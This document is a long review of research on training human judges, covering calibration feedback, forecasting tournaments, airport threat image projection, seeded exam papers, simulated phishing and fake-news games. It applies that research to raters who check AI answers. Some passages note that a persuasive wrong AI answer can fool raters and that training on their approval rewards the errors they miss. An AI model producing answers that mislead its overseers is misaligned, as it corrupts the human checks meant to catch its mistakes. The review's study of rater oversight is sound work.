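The analysts took two kinds of test, both about the populations of large cities. In one, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Only 56% of the ranges did, averaged over the tests before and after the course, so the analysts were very overconfident, though the course reduced their overconfidence. In the other test, they judged statements comparing two cities as true or false and said how sure they were. Their confidence averaged 12 points below their accuracy, and the course made them more underconfident. Analysts' improvement on one test was almost uncorrelated with their improvement on the other (the correlation was −0.06).

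Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident but no better at telling when to be confident. They point out that its examples mostly warn against overconfidence. The study had no control group, so practice could explain some of the change, but practice alone wouldn't obviously lead people to give wider ranges and less confident true-or-false judgments. Accuracy on the true-or-false statements was about the same before the course (80%) and after it (76%). Thinking of reasons an answer might be wrong apparently doesn't help much if the person lacks the fact that would settle it.

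Outcome feedback can raise or lower confidence, depending on how hard the items are. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1987), who gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were difficult. Those who then learned the answers became slightly underconfident on 30 later questions, while those who didn't stayed overconfident. Stankov and Crawford (1997), however, found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel's explanation is that outcome feedback helps calibration when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing.

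Most gold items are easy, so feedback on them could make raters overconfident. Arkes and colleagues' results with practice questions suggest that including a few gold items that look easy but aren't would lower raters' confidence. But the evidence shows only that such questions lower confidence overall, so raters might become equally doubtful about their right and wrong answers.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), the latter of whom had helped run the 1980 training study, raise a more basic doubt in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. They conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They argue that a sensible person who learns each outcome before making the next judgment should always expect to be well calibrated. Without such feedback, she should expect this only if she regards the events as independent.

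A rater might judge ten answers that all rely on the same medical website. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the website is reliable. If it is, all ten answers are right, and if it isn't, all ten are wrong. She sensibly says 80% for each, but either all or none of them will turn out to be right, so her calibration table will look poor either way. Raters are often in this position, because one AI system may produce many answers with the same flaw and nobody tells the raters the outcome on ordinary items. Spreading gold items over many systems and topics would reduce the problem.

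### Training in forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which university teams forecast world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a training experiment that one team, the Good Judgment Project, ran over all four years. Forecasters gave probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They chose among 100 to 150 questions a year and could update their forecasts until the answer was known.

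The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to a training course or to no training, and forecasters who returned stayed in the same condition. The course took less than an hour and covered the difference between calibration and discrimination, common biases, averaging several estimates, and the use of comparison classes. Using a comparison class means asking how often events of the same type happen before considering the details of the particular event. For example, to estimate the probability that a government will fall this year, a forecaster would start from the share of similar governments that fall in a typical year.

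The tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and so runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says 50% scores 0.5.

| Year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% or 11%, for two versions of the course |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

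This is better evidence than most laboratory studies provide, because the questions were difficult and varied, the assignment was random, and the result came out the same way four times. The gains are modest but useful. In the first two years, individual forecasters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 or 0.09, so the course improved the average score by about half a standard deviation.

It is harder to say what the course taught. Chang and colleagues note that other analyses of the tournaments found gains in both calibration and discrimination. These gains go beyond what calibration feedback achieved in the laboratory, perhaps because the course also taught ways of thinking about the questions. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to say which of the ten principles they had used in a forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes scored clearly better, while those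 that used the principles about political analysis, taken together, scored no differently. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier.

Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had also competed in the first scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, untrained veterans scored 0.36, slightly worse than the untrained newcomers' 0.33. The veterans had received a year's performance feedback, since forecasters could see their own score and rank. But a forecaster can't tell from a Brier score and a rank whether she is overconfident, and Benson and Önkal's results suggest that this is the information that helps.

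The sample was unusual because about two thirds of the forecasters in the last two years reported some graduate education, and the researchers included only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. Paid raters working through a queue might benefit less from a one-hour course.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports an experiment in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Training in the app took under 30 minutes and needed no instructor or teaching materials. A more challenging version modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The researchers got this result by matching participants who were similar on measured characteristics. Matching can't adjust for unmeasured differences, such as how closely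 a student follows football. They call the result a proof of concept that needs further testing.

### Whether calibration carries over to other subjects

The app's training was generic, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that its effect carried over to football. Other studies have tested transfer more directly, with mixed results. Adams and Adams (1961) found that people who had trained on a series of tasks also became better calibrated on a different one, but by less than on the tasks they had practised. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest transfer to several related probability tasks and none to two others.

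Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) trained people on general knowledge questions and then tested their memory as eyewitnesses. The training reduced overconfidence about what they had seen, but it didn't improve their calibration index or their discrimination. This fits Kelly and Mandel's interpretation that people learn to be less sure in general and carry that habit over to other tasks.

In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether a company could train all its staff on general knowledge and expect the benefit to carry over to their technical work. The 54 participants were students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering. They gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right number, for questions such as how many countries the Nile crosses. After a test of 30 such questions, the 25 people in the trained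 group received a document with their calibration results and advice to give wider ranges. Everyone then took two more tests of 20 questions each, one on general knowledge and one on petroleum engineering.

In the trained group, the share of ranges that contained the right number rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge questions. The untrained group stayed at around half on all three tests. On petroleum engineering questions, the two groups did almost equally well, with the trained group at about 50%.

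Babadimas and colleagues give two conflicting interpretations of this result. The trained group showed no gain on engineering over the untrained group, which suggests that the training didn't transfer. But the trained group's score rose about 8 points from its own initial test, from 42% to 50%, which suggests some transfer. That rise was roughly half its gain on general knowledge. Both interpretations assume that the tests were equally difficult, and the untrained group's steady scores support that. The researchers conclude only that any transfer was incomplete.

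The comparison with the untrained group deserves more weight, because it allows for anything that would have changed without training. The trained group had started slightly lower, perhaps by chance, and some of its 8 points could be a return to normal. But the design has weaknesses that make even this comparison shaky:

- The researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback document from the trained group to the untrained one. They had been in the trained group and may have read part of the document, and they were probably less attentive than the others.
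- 72% of the untrained group had learned about calibration before, compared with 40% of the trained group. The researchers found that this made no visible difference to scores.
- With 25 and 29 people in the groups, the study could easily have missed a small amount of transfer.
- The engineering questions had to suit students in every year of the degree, so they weren't a demanding test of expertise.

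Babadimas and colleagues suspect that the students didn't realise the lesson applied to their own field. All three tests asked for 80% ranges in the same format, but people may think differently about subjects they have studied. The researchers suggest telling participants to apply the training to the new subject, which would show how much can transfer under the best conditions. An organiser could do the same with raters who train on arithmetic and then move to medical answers.

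Even if the training had transferred fully, it would have done little more than widen people's ranges. Someone who says that the Nile crosses between 0 and 1,000 countries will always be right. If she gave eight ranges like that and two that were certain to miss, she would be perfectly calibrated at 80% without knowing anything about rivers.

### Why a persuasive answer is a different problem

Nobody in these studies was trying to mislead the judge. Paintings and football fixtures don't come with persuasive arguments for the wrong answer. Governments do sometimes mislead forecasters, but their statements were one source among many. A preference rater often has little to go on besides the answer itself, which may contain a convincing argument for a wrong conclusion.

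Stone and Opel suggest that people form a judgment and then translate it into a number, and that calibration training improves the translation. If so, the training can teach a rater to report 80% instead of 95% when she feels nearly certain. But a persuasive wrong answer affects the judgment itself. It makes her feel as certain as a right answer does, so any correction to the number will apply to both.

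A rater can therefore be well calibrated and easy to fool. Suppose she makes 1,000 judgments, all with 90% confidence. As in the earlier example of a queue, 900 are on ordinary items, of which she gets 95% right, and 100 are on persuasive wrong answers, of which she gets 35% right. She is right on 855 + 35 = 890 judgments, or 89%, so her calibration table looks almost perfect. If the organiser sends every item below 80% confidence to a second rater, the second rater will see none of the 65 persuasive wrong answers that fooled her.

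Feedback from an ordinary gold set would make the rater more overconfident on persuasive answers. If the set contains no such answers, she will learn that she was right on 95% of the judgments she made at 90% confidence. She will reasonably start saying 95%, including on persuasive answers, where she is right 35% of the time.

In most preference work, the record of a comparison contains only the rater's choice, so her confidence doesn't reach the reward model. Better calibration can change that record only if it changes what she does, for instance by making her look something up when she has doubts. The closest evidence of this comes from the forecasting tournaments. In the first year, trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35 for untrained ones, and people who returned to questions more often were more accurate. Training had a statistically clear effect on how often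 people returned only in that year. Forecasters also had a reason to return, since new information arrived every week, whereas an AI answer in a rating queue stays the same.

An organiser who records confidence could make separate calibration tables for the ordinary and the persuasive gold items. For the rater in the example, the 90% row would show 95% right on ordinary items and 35% on persuasive ones. If training taught her to recognise persuasive errors, the 35% would rise, or she would start reporting lower confidence on persuasive items than on ordinary ones. If it only made her more cautious, her confidence would fall by about the same amount on both.

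## Seeded test items in airport screening, exam marking and phishing tests

For years, airports, exam boards and large companies have put items with known answers into live work and told staff how they did. Airport screening and phishing detection also involve deliberate deception, which the calibration experiments lacked. A weapon hidden in a bag or a fraudulent email that looks genuine resembles a persuasive wrong answer more closely than a trivia question or a painting does.

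### Weapons projected into real bags

Airport screeners use X-ray images to decide which bags need a search. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns straight away that it was artificial, and one who misses it gets a message saying they missed it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, British regulations cover the use of TIP for cabin baggage, and the defence company has supported it for over 20 years. Screeners whose monthly performance drops below a set standard must attend remedial training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing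 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

TIP records can show how detection changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners with a high workload began to detect less after ten minutes. The drop was 2% at first and then accelerated. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from Basel, notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period.

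The records are much less informative about real weapons. When a screener misses a real knife, usually nobody finds out, so the airport can't compare her TIP score with her score on real threats. Becker and colleagues (2026) still say only that TIP may directly help screeners detect rare threats. The TIP detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who sent every bag for a search would score 100%.

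Projected images can also look wrong. Screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reported weapons that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, sat at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings, or were unnaturally distorted. A screener who learns to spot these faults will get better at detecting projected weapons but not real ones, just as a rater can learn to recognise altered gold items.

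### Why people miss rare targets

TIP may also help by making threats seem more common. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers in an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later found the same pattern with newly trained airport screeners (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*).

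Nearly all of the low-prevalence effect is response bias. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where about half of the images contained a target with one where 30% or fewer did. When targets were rare, people were about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one. Their ability to tell images with targets from those without changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Smaller studies found larger shifts in reluctance, so selective publication may have inflated the 1.8, but nearly all the shifts were in the same direction.

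Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2.5 and no bias. She catches 89% of weapons and wrongly flags 11% of harmless bags. After months of harmless bags she becomes less willing to raise the alarm, and her bias measure c rises from 0 to 0.75. She now catches 69% of weapons and flags 2.3% of harmless bags. Her misses have nearly tripled, although her ability to tell weapons from harmless items is unchanged, with d′ still at 2.5.

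Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in a 2007 study, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection. This was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback after every image, while the rest of the task had rare targets and no feedback. It also raised false alarms.

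Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the 2013 experiment, in which newly trained screeners looked at five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in all but the fourth set. The screeners found more of them in that set and kept some of this advantage in the fifth, when the objects were rare again. Caruso and colleagues report that, in the experiments with bursts, people became readier to report a target and stayed so into the next stretch of rare targets. That counts as a success at an airport, because someone can open the bag to check and a false alarm takes only a few minutes. A preference rater who becomes quicker to suspect an answer can't check it unless the organiser gives her the time and tools.

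Feedback can also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "no target" was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present. TIP mostly avoids this because it sends messages about projected weapons and false alarms, not about the thousands of harmless bags that a screener correctly lets through. For a preference rater, the rare target is a pair in which the more polished answer is wrong. If a gold set has few such pairs, outcome feedback could make her less ready to reject a polished answer.

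Feedback can have an effect even when it is false. In work that Caruso and colleagues review, researchers told people they had missed targets when there had been none, and those people then found more rare targets. In a mammogram task, summaries that exaggerated the number of misses made people report too many cancers. Learning what a target looks like doesn't easily explain either result.

### Seeded targets that resemble the real ones, and ones that don't

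Becker and colleagues tested a method much like threat image projection (TIP) with students who searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In one round, each student judged 250 displays without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. In another round, they judged 250 more, along with 50 seeded displays with feedback. For 50 of the students, the seeded displays were scattered through the round and all contained a T. For the other 52, the seeded displays came together halfway through the round and half contained a T. Both groups detected more of the rare targets in the round with seeded displays, and the two arrangements worked about equally well.

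A second experiment with 160 students tested whether seeding one target also improves detection of another. The students had to look for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often the seeded displays contained each letter. Detection rose most for a letter that appeared in all the seeded displays, less for letters that appeared in some of them, and not at all for a letter that never appeared in them.

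The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students to distinguish search errors, in which the student never looked at the target, from identification errors, in which the student looked at it but didn't recognise it. Seeding raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Search errors fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays that contained a target, but identification errors didn't change reliably. Students had learned to look first at shapes that resembled the common seeded target.

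A persuaded rater makes something closer to an identification error, because she reads the step that turns 85 minutes into an hour and a quarter and accepts it. If seeding affected raters as it affected these students, it would direct their attention to the kinds of error in the gold set without making them better at recognising an error they had read and missed. Judging arguments is very different from identifying letter shapes, though, so the result may not carry over, and a rater who checked every time conversion after meeting a few bad ones would still benefit.

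Becker and colleagues interpreted their results as better discrimination, because false alarms didn't rise. This conflicts with the larger literature, and the false alarm rates, at around 1%, were too low to settle the matter. On the scale used to calculate d′, a shift in response bias alone could raise detection from 68.0% to 75.6% while raising false alarms only from 1% to about 1.8%. That is about one extra false alarm per student across 120 displays without a target, which is easy to miss in a group of 32. A fourth experiment suggested that seeding works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't produce the benefit.

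Training people to find weapons has similar limits. innovations-report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes a laboratory study in which 16 volunteers practised finding knives in X-rayed luggage. They improved, but the improvement didn't carry over to new images with knives of a different size. The 2007 bursts by Wolfe's group gave more encouraging results, since their guns and knives weren't the same ones as in the rest of the task. Together, these results suggest that seeding can help people find new examples of a familiar type, but not a type they haven't seen.

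The labour spent on seeding could also go to other uses. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* reports that adding seeded test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

### Pre-scored papers in a marker's pile

Of the three jobs, marking essays and spoken answers is the closest to preference rating in its daily routine. A marker judges the quality of one answer after another against a written guide. To monitor the marking, an exam board can mix in papers that senior examiners have already scored and that the marker can't tell from the rest. The board compares her scores with the agreed ones, and can then send her the differences or stop her from marking if they are too large.

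Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2014) describe an online version for CELPIP, an English test that people take when they apply for Canadian citizenship or immigration, in which markers see their own scores beside those of experts. The testing company ETS uses feedback both in training and during live scoring. In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019) asked ETS markers on tests such as TOEFL how effective they thought the feedback was, but the survey did not measure whether their marks improved.

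A marker may be too severe or too lenient overall, or she may rank the papers badly. Suppose the agreed scores for five papers are 12, 9, 15, 7 and 11, and she gives 10, 7, 13, 5 and 9. Her ranking is perfect but every score is 2 marks too low, so once she is told this, she can match the experts by adding 2 marks to each. Suppose instead that she gives 9, 12, 15, 7 and 11 because the second paper, though weaker than the first, was beautifully written. Her average is already right, so no general adjustment would help, and she would have to learn what was wrong with the second paper.

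Feedback on severity is therefore mostly norming, and it can work quickly. In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen randomly assigned 93 new markers to receive zero, one or two rounds of individual feedback, and found that the feedback significantly reduced some of the systematic errors in their scores. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers scoring spoken English already met the standard of a working test for severity and consistency before they were trained or had seen the scoring guide. Example answers may have been enough for them to reach that standard. Training then increased how much they agreed with one another.

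The gains differ between people and may fade. Knoch and other researchers reported good results from giving markers individual feedback in 2005, but their later work was more mixed. *Investigating the effect of classroom-based feedback on speaking assessment* (2022) found that inexperienced markers benefited more than experienced ones, whose habits were harder to change. It also found that the effect might not last, so markers would need further training throughout the scoring period to stay consistent. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites Knoch's 2011 work in recommending that markers get feedback immediately after rating, but the evidence on timing is weaker than the advice.

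Few studies isolate the effect of feedback. According to *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, training courses for teachers who mark essays have combined practice, comparison with expert scores, discussion and video. Their evaluations had no group that only practised, so any improvement could have come entirely from marking more essays. Markers also have only the senior examiners' opinions to learn from, including any mistakes in them.

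### Fake phishing emails

A phishing email tries to trick someone into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake website. Many companies send their own staff imitations, known as simulated phishing. An employee who clicks lands on a page that explains the trick and gives tips for next time, a method called embedded training. It resembles hidden gold with outcome feedback, except that only people who fail get the feedback. An email's lure is the story it uses to get a click, such as a missed parcel.

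In early research, laboratory volunteers who received embedded training got better at spotting phishing, and some companies saw their failure rates fall. But failure rates depend so heavily on the lure that a falling rate may only mean that later emails were less convincing. Two large experiments avoided this problem by using randomly chosen control groups.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month study of 14,733 employees at a partner company. Each employee received eight different simulated phishing emails. The company randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page if they fell for one. The page, which they did not have to read, showed the warning signs they had missed and included tips, a video and quizzes.

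| | No training page | Training page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,087 | 3,593 |
| Dangerous actions, such as entering a password | 2,155 | 2,730 |
| Employees who clicked on two or more emails | 647 | 801 |

The group with the training page did worse. Its employees clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% in the other group, and took 27% more dangerous actions. Each email was different, so every later one tested whether people had learned something that applied to a new lure.

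To find out why, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and got 151 complete answers. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had saved them from a real attack. This explanation is plausible and fits Doroudi and colleagues' suggestion that reassuring feedback makes people less careful, but the survey is a weak test of it because the sample was small and self-selected.

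Lain and colleagues also put a warning on top of the simulated emails for two thirds of the employees, telling them that the email looked suspicious. Employees with a short warning clicked 1,427 times and those with a detailed one 1,289 times, compared with 3,964 clicks from the third without a warning. The warnings therefore cut clicks by about two thirds, a far larger effect than any training achieved. But the company added them only to its simulated emails, not to real suspicious ones, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

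Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. The organisation randomly assigned employees to a control group, who saw only an error page after clicking, or to one of four kinds of training. The training was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email that had fooled them.

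Training helped slightly. Employees in the training groups had 9.5% lower odds of failing a simulation than the control group (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), and their failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The four kinds of training had almost the same results, and the following figures for each lure are averages across them.

| Lure | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
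| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of lure mattered far more than training did. The vacation email fooled almost a third of people in either condition. Employees who had clicked on a fake login warning had learned about the signs of phishing, but apparently not enough to doubt an email about vacation. The share of employees fooled at least once grew from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so people who had passed several tests could still fail the next one.

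These averages understate what training did for the people who received it. Only employees who clicked saw training, so most people in the training groups had seen none when a given email arrived. If 30% had, and the whole 1.7-point difference came from them, their failure rate would have fallen by nearly 6 points. That would be a worthwhile gain, though still much smaller than the gap in failure rates between a weak lure and a strong one.

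Few of those people studied the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees formally completed 24% of them. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than others assigned to interactive training. Among those assigned to reading pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Employees chose whether to finish, so neither comparison was randomised. Ho and colleagues doubt that diligence alone explains the benefit of interactive training, since diligent people who finished the reading pages did no better. The apparent harm from reading pages is harder to believe, because employees randomly assigned to them failed less often than the control group, and only people who kept clicking could complete several sessions.

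The two experiments found that training had small effects, harmful in one and beneficial in the other. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain's group, found a slight improvement from training, but employees did just as well after an email that only warned them of consequences if they failed again. Most of the benefit may therefore come from remembering that phishing exists. Siadati and colleagues' analysis of 19,000 employees at another company concluded that training did make people better at recognising persuasive attacks, but that company hadn't assigned the training at random.

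None of these experiments can show whether training made employees better at telling fake emails from genuine ones, because they counted clicks on fake emails but not genuine emails that employees ignored or deleted out of suspicion. Even the 1.7-point gain could reflect only more caution rather than more skill, and the success of a simple warning email suggests that it does.

### How the three jobs compare

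| | Airport screening | Exam marking | Phishing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone try to fool the person? | Yes, but very rarely | Candidates want to impress, mostly by answering well | Yes, often |
| Do seeded items resemble real ones? | Images of real weapons, sometimes badly placed | Yes, they are ordinary papers | They imitate mass phishing, not attacks written for one person |
| Does anyone learn the truth about ordinary items? | Yes if the screener has the bag searched, rarely if she lets it through | No, only what senior examiners think | Sometimes, when IT staff check a reported email or an attack succeeds |

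Preference rating combines difficulties from all three settings. As in exam marking, nobody learns the correct judgement for most ordinary items. As in airport screening, the dangerous items may be rare enough that raters stop expecting them. Like a phishing email, an AI answer can be persuasive and misleading, even if nobody intended to deceive the rater. Training a system on raters' approval rewards any error they fail to notice.

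The phishing results are the most relevant to the main question because employees faced messages designed to convince them, and researchers tested them on lures they hadn't seen. The results are also a hard test of feedback, since employees busy with other work closed the training page within seconds. Paid raters could be required to read such a page, but Ho and colleagues report that *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found no benefit from mandatory training.

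A company can write a new phishing lure whenever it likes and measure how many people fall for it, without waiting for a real attack. An organiser of rating work could likewise keep some types of persuasive error out of feedback and test raters on them later. If UC San Diego Health had sent only emails about login problems, it would have seen failures fall by two thirds and never learned that the vacation email still fooled people.

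## Experiments that train people to spot misleading messages and wrong AI advice

The phishing researchers counted how often employees fell for fake emails but not how often they rejected genuine ones. Researchers who study false news can count both errors because they show people headlines already known to be true or false. Some also train people almost as a gold system does, by having them judge labelled examples with feedback and then testing them on new ones.

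### A game about making fake news

Much of this research concerns *Bad News*, a free browser game that over a million people have played. The player runs a fake news site and wins followers by using six manipulation techniques, such as stirring up emotions, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. Roozenbeek and van der Linden designed it around inoculation theory, the idea that seeing a weakened form of a persuasive trick helps people resist the full version later.

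Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned almost 200 people to play either Bad News or Tetris. Before and after playing, everyone rated the reliability of the same 18 false and 3 true social media posts. Ratings of the false posts fell by 0.60 standard deviations more among people who had played Bad News. None of the posts appeared in the game, so this looks like transfer to new material.

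However, ratings of false posts would also fall if the game had changed only people's response bias. Suppose someone rates four true headlines 6, 5, 4 and 3 on a seven-point scale and four false ones 5, 3, 2 and 2, then lowers every rating by one point after a lesson on fake news. Her average for the false headlines drops from 3 to 2, but she still ranks the eight headlines in the same order.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies with a method that separates response bias from discrimination:

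1. Treat each point on the rating scale as a possible cutoff between "true" and "false".
2. For each cutoff, find the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines rated at or above it.
3. Plot the first share against the second, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.
4. Measure the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who separates true from false perfectly.

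The AUC also equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 13/16, or 0.81, both before and after the lesson. This measure is convenient for preference rating because a rater choosing between a right answer and a wrong one is doing much the same task.

The five studies covered Bad News and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played either game and by 0.09 among people who played Tetris or nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suspicion, measured as a general leaning towards "false", rose by 0.57 among the players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

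The difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the data are still compatible with the games improving discrimination by as much as 0.4. The evidence that the games made people more suspicious is stronger.

In one of the five studies, with more than 14,000 players, discrimination did improve. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the headlines. The study's researchers had invented the false ones, such as a pay dispute delaying the last series of *Game of Thrones*. The true ones, such as President Trump's wish for a border wall, had been widely reported, so players who became more doubtful in general would still have believed them.

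Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, ran the Tetris comparison four more times with 353 Canadian students, using 24 false and 8 true posts. Belief in the false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations among Bad News players, which replicated the original result. Their belief in the true posts also fell, by 0.51, and the AUC didn't change. The drop was clearly larger for false posts in one of the four runs (0.64 against 0.36), but not in the pooled data.

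### Practice on labelled headlines

*Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) has the design closest to visible gold. Participants judged 42 real headlines, half of them true, learned after each one whether they were right, and got a score after every 14. They then rated 36 new headlines without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to this practice, to a version of it with badges and a progress bar, to Bad News, or to no training.

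| Training | AUC on new headlines |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Practice with feedback | 0.79 |
| Practice with feedback, badges and progress bar | 0.81 |
| Bad News | 0.79 |

The researchers calculated that the data were about 38 times more likely if training made no difference than if it did. Participants also got worse during the practice. The gap between the share of true headlines they accepted and the share of false headlines they accepted fell from 0.60 in the first block to 0.51 in the third, so they may have been tired or bored.

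This discouraging result suggests that being told "right" or "wrong" may not be enough, but the experiment had a weakness. The headlines showed their sources in practice but not in the test, so anyone who had learned to rely on the source could no longer do so. Practice also seemed to lower ratings of false headlines slightly, by about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, without lowering ratings of true ones, though this comparison was exploratory.

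Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), whose team includes the designers of Bad News, got a better result with richer feedback in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In the first experiment, everyone played the game and then rated 12 new posts. After each post, a randomly chosen half learned whether it was false, whether their rating was right, and which manipulation technique it used. They could also read more about each technique.

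A week later, all 191 participants rated a set of posts that they had seen before the game but had never received feedback on. Compared with those who played without feedback, participants who got feedback trusted the false posts less (by 0.56 standard deviations) and the true posts more (by 1.03), whereas general suspicion would have lowered trust in both.

Part of that gain may reflect how people used the scale. In this experiment, participants got positive feedback only for ratings near the ends, such as 1 or 2 for a false post. Someone who rates true posts 5 and false posts 3 already separates them perfectly. Learning to rate them 7 and 1 would triple the gap between the averages without improving discrimination. A second experiment, with more than 300 people, included a group who learned only whether their rating was on the correct side of the midpoint. Feedback also improved ratings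 of both true and false posts in that experiment. However, each test had only three true posts, so the larger of the two gains is based on very few posts.

Leder and colleagues also added feedback exercises to the public versions of the games, where they couldn't assign players at random. *Re-examining the bad news game*, by the critics Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), gives signal detection figures for three of these trials. In the largest, with 2,558 players, those who got feedback improved their discrimination by only 0.06 standard deviations. Their suspicion rose by 0.16, compared with 0.35 among players without feedback. Discrimination rose by 0.06 and 0.19 in the other two trials. Seabrooke and colleagues call such effects negligible, which seems fair for the two gains of 0.06. Feedback that covers true items may still help limit the suspicion that a lesson on trickery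 creates.

### The dispute since the reanalysis

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improve people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information. According to a commentary by Stafford, *Helping people spot misinformation*, they found no shift in response bias. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20.

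Both analyses cover interventions other than games, which explains part of the disagreement. Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the game studies common to both sides, Lu and colleagues found mostly lower trust in real news. Each side also has a stake in the question. Van der Linden, one of Simchon's co-authors, helped design Bad News, and Higham's group has proposed practice on examples as a better method.

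Seabrooke and colleagues also ran a new trial to check the most impressive result for the game, an Indian study of 1,002 people in which discrimination rose by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study saw the same set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. The new trial, with 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets for half of them. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion didn't change reliably either. Each test had only two true and six false headlines, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

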